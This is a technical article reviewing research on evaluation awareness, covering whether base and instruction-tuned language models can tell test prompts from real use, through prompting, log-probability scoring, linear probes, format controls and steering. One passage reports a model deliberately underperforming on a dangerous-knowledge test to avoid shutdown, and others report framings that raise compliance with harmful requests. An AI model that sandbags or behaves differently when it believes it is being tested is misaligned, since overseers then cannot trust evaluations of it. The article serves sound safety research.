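Examples pose a bigger problem when the question is whether a text is a test. Suppose every example labelled "evaluation" is a multiple-choice question and every one labelled "deployment" is a casual message. A model could score well by copying that pattern, even if it had not associated either kind of text with testing before it read the prompt. The result would then show only that the model can learn the distinction from three examples. Researchers could reduce this risk by mixing the formats within each label. Or they could use examples of an unrelated yes-or-no question, which would show the model how to answer without showing it what a test looks like.

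*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) suggests which patterns a small model might copy. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models with 1 to 14 billion weights to classify texts, including 200 SAD oversight items, and to explain their reasoning. In models with under 5 billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons were about the format of the task or artificial details such as invented names. Near 12 billion weights, about 35% were about the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark that the model recognised. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect what determined an answer. Asking for explanations is also of little use with a base model, which might not produce a relevant one.

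It is better not to rely on the model's writing at all. At the point where the answer should begin, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, including those that begin "evaluation" and "deployment". Researchers can calculate a score directly from these:

score = ln p(evaluation) − ln p(deployment)

Comparing the probabilities of the two answers gives a result for every item, even if the model would have continued with something else. Tice and colleagues used a similar method to give their base models a multiple-choice personality test. They took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice and repeated the questions in six layouts. Singh and Chaudhary used the difference between the two answers' scores in Phi-3, a post-trained model, to find which words in a prompt pushed it towards "evaluation". The method becomes less reliable if both answers are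 very improbable, because a small difference between them may have little to do with the question. Few-shot examples help by making it likely that one of the two answers comes next.

Researchers scoring the answers also have to account for a model's general tendency to say "yes". In the unmodified run above, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 78.7% of test transcripts as evaluations, but also 67.1% of real ones. AUROC does not correct for this tendency if it is stronger for some transcripts than others, but researchers could do so by asking both whether a transcript is a test and whether it is real.

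Let L₁ be the logarithm of the odds of "yes" when the question is whether a transcript comes from a test, and L₂ the same quantity when the question is whether it comes from real use. Suppose that each is the sum of a general inclination to say "yes", b, and a signal about the transcript, s, which counts in opposite directions:

L₁ = b + s and L₂ = b − s, so (L₁ − L₂) / 2 = s

In an invented example, a test transcript has b = 1.0 and s = 0.4, and a real conversation has b = 2.0 and s = −0.3. Asking the model only whether each text is a test gives the real conversation a higher score (1.7) than the test transcript (1.4). Taking half the difference between the scores for the two questions corrects the order, giving 0.4 for the test transcript and −0.3 for the real conversation. This method works only if the model's inclination to say "yes" is about the same for both questions.

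Even then, a single pair of questions would not be enough. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the question. On two benchmarks, it labeled at most 5% of the transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions from 28 candidates, based on cost and on how well they worked for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that using this set with other models could lower AUROC by up to 0.08, compared with questions chosen for each model. The loss could be larger for a base model, which is less like GPT-4.1 than the assistants in that comparison are. Researchers choosing questions for a base model would need to use separate transcripts from the ones they test it on, or they might select questions that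 worked only by chance.

It would also help to ask the base model a control question that it should be able to answer, in the same form and about the same transcripts, such as whether the conversation is about programming. A failure to identify tests would be informative only if the model answered the control question well. If it did badly on both, the experiment would show only that the model was not answering questions.

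No published study seems to have asked base models the test-or-deployment question with all of these precautions, though someone may have done so outside the academic literature. Nayan and colleagues do not report giving their base models solved examples or asking the question both ways round. Their transcript results therefore show at most that base models do badly when asked much as one would ask an assistant.

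### Whether framing changes what base models write

Researchers can also leave out the question and test whether a model behaves differently when the prompt describes the situation differently. Nayan and colleagues did this with harmful requests from HarmBench. They gave the 35 models each request in its original form and with four framings, including the statements about a grader and a real situation. Another language model, GPT-5.4 nano, judged 19,775 replies, or 113 per model for each of the five versions.

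The largest increase Nayan and colleagues reported was in base Qwen2 7B, whose compliance rate rose by 30.1 percentage points when the prompt described a hypothetical situation. This works out to a net increase of 34 compliant replies out of 113. It is very unlikely to be noise, because when the researchers ran identical harmless prompts twice, the rates differed by an average of only 0.14 points.

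The effect was far from general. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between an original prompt and a framed one were significant. Nayan and colleagues do not say which framing contained the hypothetical wording, but the two possible ones each raised average compliance across the 35 models by only 0.1 points. This implies that compliance among the other 34 models fell by about 0.8 points on average. When the researchers judged replies by keywords instead of with a language model, only one of the 140 comparisons was significant.

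It is also unclear what compliance means for a base model. An assistant complies with a harmful request when it does what the user asked but could have refused. A base model might instead continue the text with a second harmful request, as if in a list, or with a news report about someone who made such a request. A judge would not count either continuation as compliance, but neither is a refusal. Even if the model continues with instructions, it has produced a plausible continuation of the document.

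The increase for Qwen2 7B could therefore reflect a change in what kind of document the prompt resembled. After a description of a hypothetical situation, a request looks more like part of a story or a written exercise, where an answer usually comes next. The model may have become more likely to answer any request, harmful or not. Nayan and colleagues describe Qwen2 7B as "lightly-aligned", which suggests that the framing overcame a weak tendency to refuse. Testing that explanation would require knowing how often the base model refused without the framing.

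Comparing fixed replies would avoid some of this ambiguity. Researchers could write one helpful answer and one refusal for each request, then measure how much more probable the base model made the answer under each framing. Harmless requests would show whether a framing favoured answers in general. The two most important framings for telling tests from deployment are the statement that the situation is real and the statement that a grader will assess the response. Nayan and colleagues report the average effects of these only for base and post-trained models together, so it is unknown whether either one changes what a typical base model writes.

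## Linear probes on base and instruction-tuned models

Getting a base model to answer questions is difficult, but a linear probe doesn't require it. Researchers run a text through the network, record the activations and calculate a score from them. Nayan and colleagues applied this method to base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On average, the probes separated test items from deployment items equally well in both, but it is uncertain how much of that separation has to do with testing.

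### How to build a probe

Nayan and colleagues took their method from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who studied Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers. Their main training set, called Simple Contrastive, has 203 questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Each has the options "yes" and "no". The procedure is as follows:

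1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" (the test version) and once with "no" (the deployment version).
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the answer in every layer. In each layer, these form a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers.
3. In each layer, average the vectors for the test versions, subtract the average for the deployment versions, and divide the result by its length. This gives a direction of length 1, which is the probe for that layer.
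4. For a new text, take the dot product of the probe with the activation vector at each token, and average the results. This is the text's score.
5. Score a set of texts whose labels are known and calculate the AUROC.

If m₁ and m₀ are the averages for the test and deployment versions, the probe is

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

An example with two-number vectors shows the calculation. Suppose two test versions produce the activations (5, 6) and (7, 4), which average (6, 5), and the deployment versions produce (3, 0) and (3, 2), which average (3, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the probe (0.6, 0.8), so a new text with activations (x, y) scores 0.6x + 0.8y.

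| New text | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question A | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Benchmark question B | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Real request C | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Real request D | (1, 6) | 5.4 |

The probe puts three of the four benchmark–request pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The method uses these texts and their labels only to check the probe, so it is stricter than training a classifier on the test items.

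The direction may still capture more than the researchers intended. The letters A and B were balanced across the training data, so a preference for one letter can't explain the result. But one version of each question contains "yes" and the other contains "no". Unless some questions reverse the meaning of "yes", the probe will include whatever generally distinguishes those two answers.

### The baselines

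Nguyen and colleagues built probes from six contrasts in all 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. For each contrast, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on the SAD oversight items. The Simple Contrastive probe did best in layer 23, and they compared it with three simpler ways of scoring the same items:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Simple Contrastive probe, layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters in the prompt | 0.598 |
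| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 0.517 |

The probe did significantly better than all three (p < 0.0001), so neither length nor punctuation alone can account for its score. A combination of such features might have come closer to the probe's score.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the cut-off that worked best on SAD to classify the prompts in four tests of deception. The probe labelled as test-like 100% of the prompts from an insider-trading test, 94.2% from a test of deliberate underperformance and 80.6% from a role-playing test, but only 37.0% from a fourth test, AI Liar. They suggest that AI Liar's short descriptions look more like real situations. They also noticed that real users' mathematical puzzles tended to receive test-like scores, which could mean that the probe responds to the form of a question.

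This study can't show whether a base model makes the distinction, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been through post-training. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* can't show this either. It used the same training questions on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found that probes worked better on larger ones, but it included only instruction-tuned models because they come with a standard chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

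For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the highest AUROC was substantially lower with two alternative templates than with the default. Base models usually have no official template, so a base model could score worse than its instruction-tuned version just because the researchers had to choose an unfamiliar layout for it.

### Eleven pairs of models

Nayan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, with 11 models tested in both base and instruction-tuned form. They report each model's best layer on a subset of the SAD oversight items. The table gives the AUROC at that layer and the layer's depth, where 1 is the last layer. The differences, averages and depths are calculated from their figures.

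| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruction-tuned | Difference | Depth, base | Depth, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.675 | 0.687 | +0.013 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.755 | 0.707 | −0.048 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.761 | 0.680 | −0.081 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.773 | 0.755 | −0.017 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.696 | 0.810 | +0.114 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
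| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 0.718 | +0.123 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.770 | 0.860 | +0.090 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.757 | 0.696 | −0.061 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.753 | 0.707 | −0.047 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.686 | 0.659 | −0.027 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.752 | 0.675 | −0.077 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.723 | −0.002 | | |

The base model scored higher in seven of the 11 pairs. Nayan and colleagues mention an unexplained anomaly in their probes of Llama 3.2 3B, but leaving out that pair barely changes the averages (0.722 for base models and 0.726 for instruction-tuned ones).

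Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on probe performance, but it raised the AUROC of the models' answers about transcripts by 0.05 to 0.17. The contrast is clearest for Gemma 2 9B. Its answers were close to chance before instruction tuning and much better afterward, but the probe worked better on the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, both the answers and the probe score improved with instruction tuning.

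This is some evidence that base models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. But the answers and the probe scores come from different texts (whole transcripts in one case, SAD items in the other). Nayan and colleagues also conclude that, in nearly all of their models, activations separate tests from deployment better than answers do. That comparison favours the probes, because each model gets a single score for its answers but the best score from many layers for its probe.

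The equal averages also don't rule out a modest effect of instruction tuning that this comparison was too small to detect. The 11 differences vary so much that a 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.05 (calculated from the differences, treating the pairs as independent).

For other kinds of information, post-training does make probes more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes trained to tell true statements from false ones made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model, at every number of labelled examples tested. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a probe for information held in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 when OLMo 2 7B went through SFT. The paper warns that this does not establish which stage formed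 the representation. SFT could have rearranged existing information into a form that suits a linear probe. Likewise, a higher score on evaluation awareness after instruction tuning would not prove that the base model did not represent the difference between tests and deployment.

The depth of the best layer does seem to differ between base and instruction-tuned models. In eight of the 11 instruction-tuned models, the best layer was between 34% and 44% of the way through the network. In the base models, it ranged from near the beginning to the end, and in five it was the last or second-to-last layer. If luck determined which layer scored best, that layer could be at any depth, so this spread is a weak reason to trust the base models' scores less. It is weak because nobody predicted the cluster in advance, and because a base model might represent the distinction in several places.

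Size does not have a clear effect either. AUROC rises steadily with size among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, as *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* would predict, but not among the Gemma 3 base models. The highest score in the table is from one of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

### Sampling error and the choice of layer

Even a score with no information about the labels will rarely have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a limited number of items. With n₁ items of one class and n₀ of the other, its standard error is

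√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

The full oversight set has 200 items of each kind, which gives a standard error of √(401 / 480,000), or about 0.03. Nayan and colleagues used a subset, so the error in their table is probably somewhat larger.

The standard error is about 0.025 for an AUROC near 0.725, and about 0.036 for the difference between two such scores if they are independent. Five of the 11 differences in the table are more than twice that. Three of these favour the instruction-tuned model and two favour the base model, so real differences between particular models may cancel out in the average.

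Choosing the best layer adds another source of error. Nayan and colleagues report each model's highest AUROC across all layers, measured on the same items they used to choose the layer. If the layers were independent and their scores were pure sampling noise around 0.5, the best one would be expected to reach about 0.55 or 0.56 in models of this depth.

Most of the scores are well above that. The exception is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.595. Counting special characters gave 0.598 on the oversight items in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so there is little reason to think this base model is responding to anything more than punctuation.

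The Qwen3 models show roughly how unstable these best-layer scores are. Nayan and colleagues probed each model with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the prompt layout but not the weights. The best AUROC changed by 0.03 on average, and by 0.05 for two of the five models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer moved from 33 to 6. Base and instruction-tuned models differ by an average of 0.06 in either direction, only about twice the difference between the two reasoning modes of the same model.

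Researchers could avoid the selection problem by choosing the layer on half of the items and reporting the AUROC on the other half. Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed it by testing their chosen probes on other datasets, including school mathematics problems and real users' requests. But they tested their random direction only in layer 23, while they chose the probe from 80 layers. A fair comparison would also select the random directions from 80 layers.

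### Why a random direction can look informative

The calculation so far assumes that an uninformative probe produces scores unrelated to the labels. But evaluation and deployment texts differ in length, topic, tone and vocabulary, all of which affect the activations, so scores along almost any direction will partly reflect these differences. In the example with two-number activations, the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the probe. If that number tracked text length, this AUROC would show only that the two sets of texts differ in length.

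How well random directions separate two classes depends mainly on one ratio, R. It is the distance between the classes' average activations divided by the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a text's activations and the average for its class. In a space with many dimensions, the gap between the classes along a random direction, measured in standard deviations of the scores, is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation R. If the scores within each class are also normal, a gap of g gives an AUROC of Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This leads to very different results for different values of R:

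| R | AUROC of the middle two-thirds of random directions | Share with an AUROC of 0.725 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 0.53 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.64 | About 5% |
| 1.0 | 0.24 to 0.76 | About 20% |

With R at 0.5, a random direction would have about a 75% chance of reaching 0.725 in at least one of 30 layers if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers the chance. But how unusual a score of 0.725 is could vary between models, depending on how much the two sets of texts differ in their activations. To test this for a given model, one can draw many random directions in every layer, keep the best layer's score for each draw, and count how often it matches the probe's score. The table by Nayan and colleagues doesn't include these random-direction scores.

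Heidari and colleagues tested random directions in all six of their models, including two from the Olmo 3 family, and found that the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. They take this as confirmation that the separation is specific to their probe. But the average AUROC of many random directions has to be close to 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and both are equally likely, so only the spread is informative. They plotted a narrow spread across ten runs, but their numbering of the directions suggests that each run included several. If they averaged over those directions before plotting, the spread for a single direction would be wider than the one they plotted.

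A probe could beat every random direction and still not be specific to tests. Subtracting one set of activations from another tends to give a direction along which activations vary a lot, and such directions can separate many kinds of text. A better comparison is with a probe built the same way from an unrelated contrast. Nguyen and colleagues trained one on 612 simple true-or-false questions about facts, none of which mention testing or deployment. It reached an AUROC of 0.795 on the oversight items, compared with 0.816 for the probe built from questions about evaluation. The difference is about the size of the sampling error in either score.

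Much of the separation probably comes from something other than a representation of being tested. True-or-false questions might resemble exam questions closely enough to bring out that representation, but both versions of each question look equally like an exam, so subtracting one from the other should remove most of the resemblance. A similar comparison would be valuable for base models, because their low scores leave little room for an effect beyond that of an unrelated contrast.

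### Scores below chance

Reversing the direction in the two-number example would lower the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25, because most pairs would then be in the wrong order. This hardly matters for a classifier, since its user can swap the labels. But one end of a contrastive probe's direction is supposed to represent testing, so a score of 0.25 means that the benchmark questions looked more like deployment than the real requests did.

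*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* plots the distance of each AUROC from 0.5, so 0.3 and 0.7 count equally as evaluation awareness. This measures how well the probe separates test texts from deployment texts, but ignores whether it ranks them in the intended order. It also roughly doubles the chance that a random direction will appear to work.

Heidari and colleagues found that whether tests scored above or below real conversations could even depend on the benchmark. In Nemotron 49B, a post-trained model, they averaged the probe's scores over all tokens and set a cut-off using mathematics and trivia questions as the tests. On MASK, a test of honesty, accuracy fell below chance and the AUROC was about 0.3. MASK and some of the other benchmarks had scored on opposite sides of real conversations, whereas a probe reading a single representation of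 testing should have scored them all on the same side.

Reversals like this may help explain why the averages over layers are so low in the table by Nayan and colleagues. Across the 11 pairs, the average is 0.55 for base models and 0.52 for instruction-tuned ones (arithmetic), with the base model higher in nine pairs. Gemma 3 4B Instruct reaches 0.755 in its best layer but averages only 0.465, so the probe must rank the items in the wrong order in many other layers. Because scores above and below 0.5 cancel out, layers can contain information even when their average is low. But the low averages mean that the direction learned from explicit questions about testing rarely points the right way for the oversight items.

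### Readable information and information in use

A high AUROC on new texts shows at most that a weighted sum of the activations carries information about the labels. Fitting the weights to labelled items can make far more information readable. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the contrastive probe reached 0.707 on the oversight items, but a logistic-regression probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on SAD items reached 0.996. Such a probe can use any consistent difference between the two sources of text, including differences the model itself does not use.

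Information that a probe can read also does not have to affect what a model does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The share of prompt items that the model recalled correctly fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe's performance on the same information showed no trend. The model apparently still represented the information but had become worse at using it.

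Probe scores for evaluation awareness are only weakly related to behaviour. Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's probe score with how strongly the model's output suggested awareness of being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of their six models, and in four of them the highest value was below the baseline from random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of such awareness, so there was little variation to predict. But Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers when it recognised a test, and linear probes could not reliably predict those marks either.

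Steering is a more direct test, since it changes the activations and measures the effect. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge and should do badly to avoid being shut down. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it was really deployed recovered 83%. The model's behaviour clearly depended on what it was told about testing, but this direction contributed little to that effect.

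Directions worked better when they came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components. The best recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. But a component labelled as representing Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that a direction represents testing.

Nayan and colleagues found almost no effect from steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a single layer, but a larger one from steering it in three layers at once. Steering towards "evaluation" in three layers lowered the AUROC of the model's answers about transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering in a random direction gave 0.685. They report that the random controls reproduced none of the effects, but when they steered the opposite way, the random direction lowered the AUROC to 0.608, almost as much as the probe direction, which lowered it to 0.601.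 So only steering towards "evaluation" had an effect on detection that can't be explained by disturbing the network.

The same push raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, whereas a push in a random direction lowered it by 2.5. If the direction represents being tested, this is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. All of these steering experiments used post-trained models, so they don't show whether the 11 base models use the information that the probes found in them.

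## Whether the probes detect tests or only the format of benchmarks

In most of the data behind these results, benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, while real users' messages tend to be informal and loosely structured. A probe could therefore separate the two by layout alone. That would still count as telling tests from deployment, and recognising a benchmark's layout helps a base model predict the next token. But a model that could recognise only the layout would miss a test that looked like ordinary use, and would mistake a student's multiple-choice homework for a test.

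### Crossing purpose with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this objection with a 2×2 format design, a dataset in which purpose and format vary separately. It has four groups of prompts:

- Evaluation in benchmark format: questions from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
- Evaluation in casual format: the opening turns of conversations from MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models reason about dialogue.
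- Deployment in casual format: users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
- Deployment in benchmark format: ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop probes from using this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each range. This left 1,076 prompts in each of the two groups. The dataset as a whole is not matched for length, since the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual turns are shorter.

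Devbunova then trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each prompt. This is an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment can show a weakness in the probing method but not what a base model represents. The standard probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual user messages. The paired probe learned from all four groups, which made format useless as a clue to the label. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation in layer 24:

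| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified nearly all of the user messages rewritten in benchmark style as evaluation, and results in other layers were almost identical. Formal language doesn't explain this, because when DeepSeek-V3 put the messages into an academic tone but left them as free-form requests, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites originally included answers, but removing the answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 95%.

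A probe trained in the standard way can therefore respond to format alone. The result is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the label "deployment" on a rewritten message describes only where the message came from. Once DeepSeek-V3 had turned a user's request into a question with four lettered options, a person who saw only the text would probably call it a test question too. Devbunova concludes that standard probes can't separate evaluation from format, but that models may still represent evaluation.

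### What the paired probe learned

The paired probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but it may instead have learned to recognise the datasets, since all of the evaluation prompts come from four benchmarks and all of the deployment prompts originate in ShareGPT.

The MuTual prompts make it likely that the probes detect only the format of benchmarks. Devbunova used only the opening turn of each conversation and left out the reasoning task that made it a test. Each prompt was therefore an ordinary remark, yet the probe classified every one as evaluation. It must have responded to some trait of the dataset, such as the short length of the turns or their style of dialogue.

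The probe also failed to generalise to other tests. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Real users could send either these requests or the opening remarks in MuTual, yet the probe classified 0% of the requests and 100% of the remarks as evaluation. That difference is easy to explain if the probe had learned what MuTual looks like.

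A linear probe can combine unrelated clues because activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose each of the four groups has its own number in the activations, which is 1 for prompts in that group and 0 for all others. A probe that adds the numbers for the two evaluation groups and subtracts those for the two deployment groups would classify every prompt correctly, even if the evaluation groups had nothing in common.

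The same numbers, with different signs, would separate any two groups from the other two. A simple check would be to train a probe on a meaningless division, with benchmark questions and casual user messages on one side and the remaining groups on the other. Devbunova does not report this check. If such a probe were as accurate as the paired one, the paired probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model has a concept of evaluation.

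The way Devbunova split the data may also have helped the paired probe, which was trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the other 20%. Each rewritten message has an original version among the casual prompts, and Devbunova doesn't say whether the two versions were always kept together. If they weren't, the probe could have learned a message's topic from one version and used it to classify the other. A conversational benchmark not used in training would be a better test.

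### Base models on the same data

Nayan and colleagues used this dataset of 5,733 prompts to test open models, including base models. When asked to classify the prompts, the base models scored close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.498 for Qwen2 7B, 0.514 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.524 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.530 for Qwen2 0.5B.

The format control made more difference to instruction-tuned models. The AUROC of Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on whole transcripts to 0.508, and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so both dropped to the level of the base models. They classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, but almost none of the user messages in benchmark format. Much of the gain from instruction tuning may therefore have been an ability to report format. Some of the drop could also be because a single prompt contains less information than a transcript.

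If a model responds only to format, its AUROC on this kind of data depends on the sizes of the groups. Let a be the share of evaluation prompts in benchmark format and b the share of deployment prompts in benchmark format. The model ranks a pair correctly if only the evaluation prompt is in benchmark format, and ties if both prompts have the same format. Counting each tie as half gives

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

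A model that detected only format would score 0.5 if benchmark format were equally common among evaluation and deployment prompts, but 0.40 if 30% of evaluation prompts and 50% of deployment prompts were in that format. Nayan and colleagues do not report how many prompts of each kind were in benchmark format, so an imbalance might help explain the lowest score they list, 0.329 for Phi-4-mini Instruct. For the same reason, Qwen2 0.5B's score of 0.03 above chance is hard to interpret, even though random error should be only about 0.01 with this many prompts.

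Nayan and colleagues also applied contrastive probes, which they had built from explicit questions about testing, to the Gemma models. The table gives the highest AUROC in any layer for the five base models. It also shows how the AUROC on the SAD oversight items changed when they added the same text to every item:

| Base model | 2×2 data | SAD items | With JSON instruction | With announcement of a test | With announcement and training warning |
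|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.680 | 0.675 | +0.068 | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.712 | 0.755 | +0.030 | +0.038 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.697 | 0.761 | +0.029 | −0.043 | −0.034 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.773 | −0.020 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.665 | 0.696 | +0.069 | +0.044 | +0.137 |
| Average (arithmetic) | 0.701 | 0.732 | +0.035 | +0.005 | +0.027 |

The scores on the 2×2 data are some of the best evidence that base models represent more than format. The probes were not trained on benchmark questions or chat messages, yet their average AUROC was only 0.03 lower than on the SAD items. Probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma models averaged 0.699, so instruction tuning again made no overall difference.

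The probes might separate the two classes by length as well as format, since the short MuTual turns are all evaluation and the longer rewritten messages are all deployment. They may also have used different information in the two datasets. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, the best layer was at or near the end of the network for SAD items but was layer 2 for the 2×2 data. Activations that early probably reflect little more than individual words and their neighbours. In the other three models, the best layer hardly changed. A separate AUROC for each format would show whether a probe could tell a real benchmark question from a rewritten message, but Nayan and colleagues report only the combined figure.

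They also used a sparse autoencoder to examine a probe direction in Gemma 3 1B Instruct. No single component closely matched the direction, and the components most aligned with its evaluation side corresponded to digits and capital letters. Another component, associated with words for "statement" in several languages, had an average activation of 12.3 on benchmark questions, 1.7 on user messages in benchmark format and 0.04 on MuTual turns. This component must respond to something more specific than layout, but it does not represent evaluation in general.

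### Why surviving a rewrite proves little

The added text in the table above hardly affected the probes. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the signal is not an artefact of surface-level framing. But they added the same words to every item and left the items themselves unchanged, so the probes could still use any difference in layout or vocabulary between evaluation and deployment items.

The additions may even have created a new clue. The announcement of a test comes before the item, and a transformer's activations depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so the announcement contributes the same amount to every score. If an item has n tokens with an average score of s, and the announcement has k tokens with an average score of c, the overall average is

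(ns + kc) / (n + k)

How much an announcement changes an item's average score depends on the item's length. For example, an item with 20 tokens and an average score of 5 ranks above one with 80 tokens and an average of 4. Adding a 40-token announcement with an average of 1 lowers their scores to 2.33 and 3.00, which reverses their order. Length might therefore account for some of the changes in the table, including the rise of 0.137 for Gemma 3 12B, which followed the longest addition. That addition also warned that training would modify an AI that did not fully comply with requirements to be helpful and harmless.

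Paraphrasing the items would be a better test because it changes their wording. Nayan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the SAD items in neutral wording, which lowered the accuracy of the models' answers by 0.051 on average, but their published probe results do not cover the paraphrased items.

The logistic-regression probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.996 on the original SAD items. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 with each of the three additions, even when the model's answers were worse than chance. Nayan and colleagues do not report an equivalent result for a base model.

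A difference-of-means probe, which is built by subtracting one average from another, stayed close to chance in the same experiment. This doesn't rule out leakage of test items into the logistic probe's training data, although Nayan and colleagues say it does. A logistic probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can memorise individual items in a way that a difference-of-means probe cannot. Their statement that they held the test items out of training is better evidence against leakage. They don't explain why this difference-of-means probe was near chance when their contrastive probe, built by the same kind of subtraction, had reached 0.707 on SAD items in the same model.

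The gap between the two methods could arise without any leakage. Suppose one number in the activations differs by 1 on average between the classes but has a standard deviation of 10 within each class. A second differs by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A difference-of-means probe gives more weight to the first number because its averages are further apart, and the probe's AUROC is about 0.53. A logistic probe can learn to rely almost entirely on the second number and reach an AUROC close to 1.

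The logistic probe's score therefore suggests that the two halves of SAD differ in some small but consistent way, perhaps in vocabulary or subject. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) quotes one of the deployment items, "Write an enthusiastic article about the pet industry." The researchers trained their own probe on 280 SAD items and balanced the order of the answer options so that the probe could not use the letters A and B to tell the classes apart. This does not remove other differences between the texts in the two classes.

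### Memorised benchmarks

A model could also recognise a test because it has seen that test before. This is possible for the 2×2 data, because MMLU, ARC and GSM8K had been public for years, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote the benchmark-style deployment prompts for the experiment. If familiar and new text produce different activations, a probe could separate the benchmark questions from these prompts in a model that had memorised the benchmarks, but memorisation would not help the model recognise an unpublished test.

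In Manek's completion test on SAD, the overlap between the models' continuations and the missing text was only 0.114 to 0.158, where 1 is a perfect match. Manek also compared the models' perplexity on 100 oversight items and 100 other SAD items. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it should be low for text that a model has memorised. In all 11 models, perplexity was 1.18 to 6.31 times as high on the oversight items as on the others.

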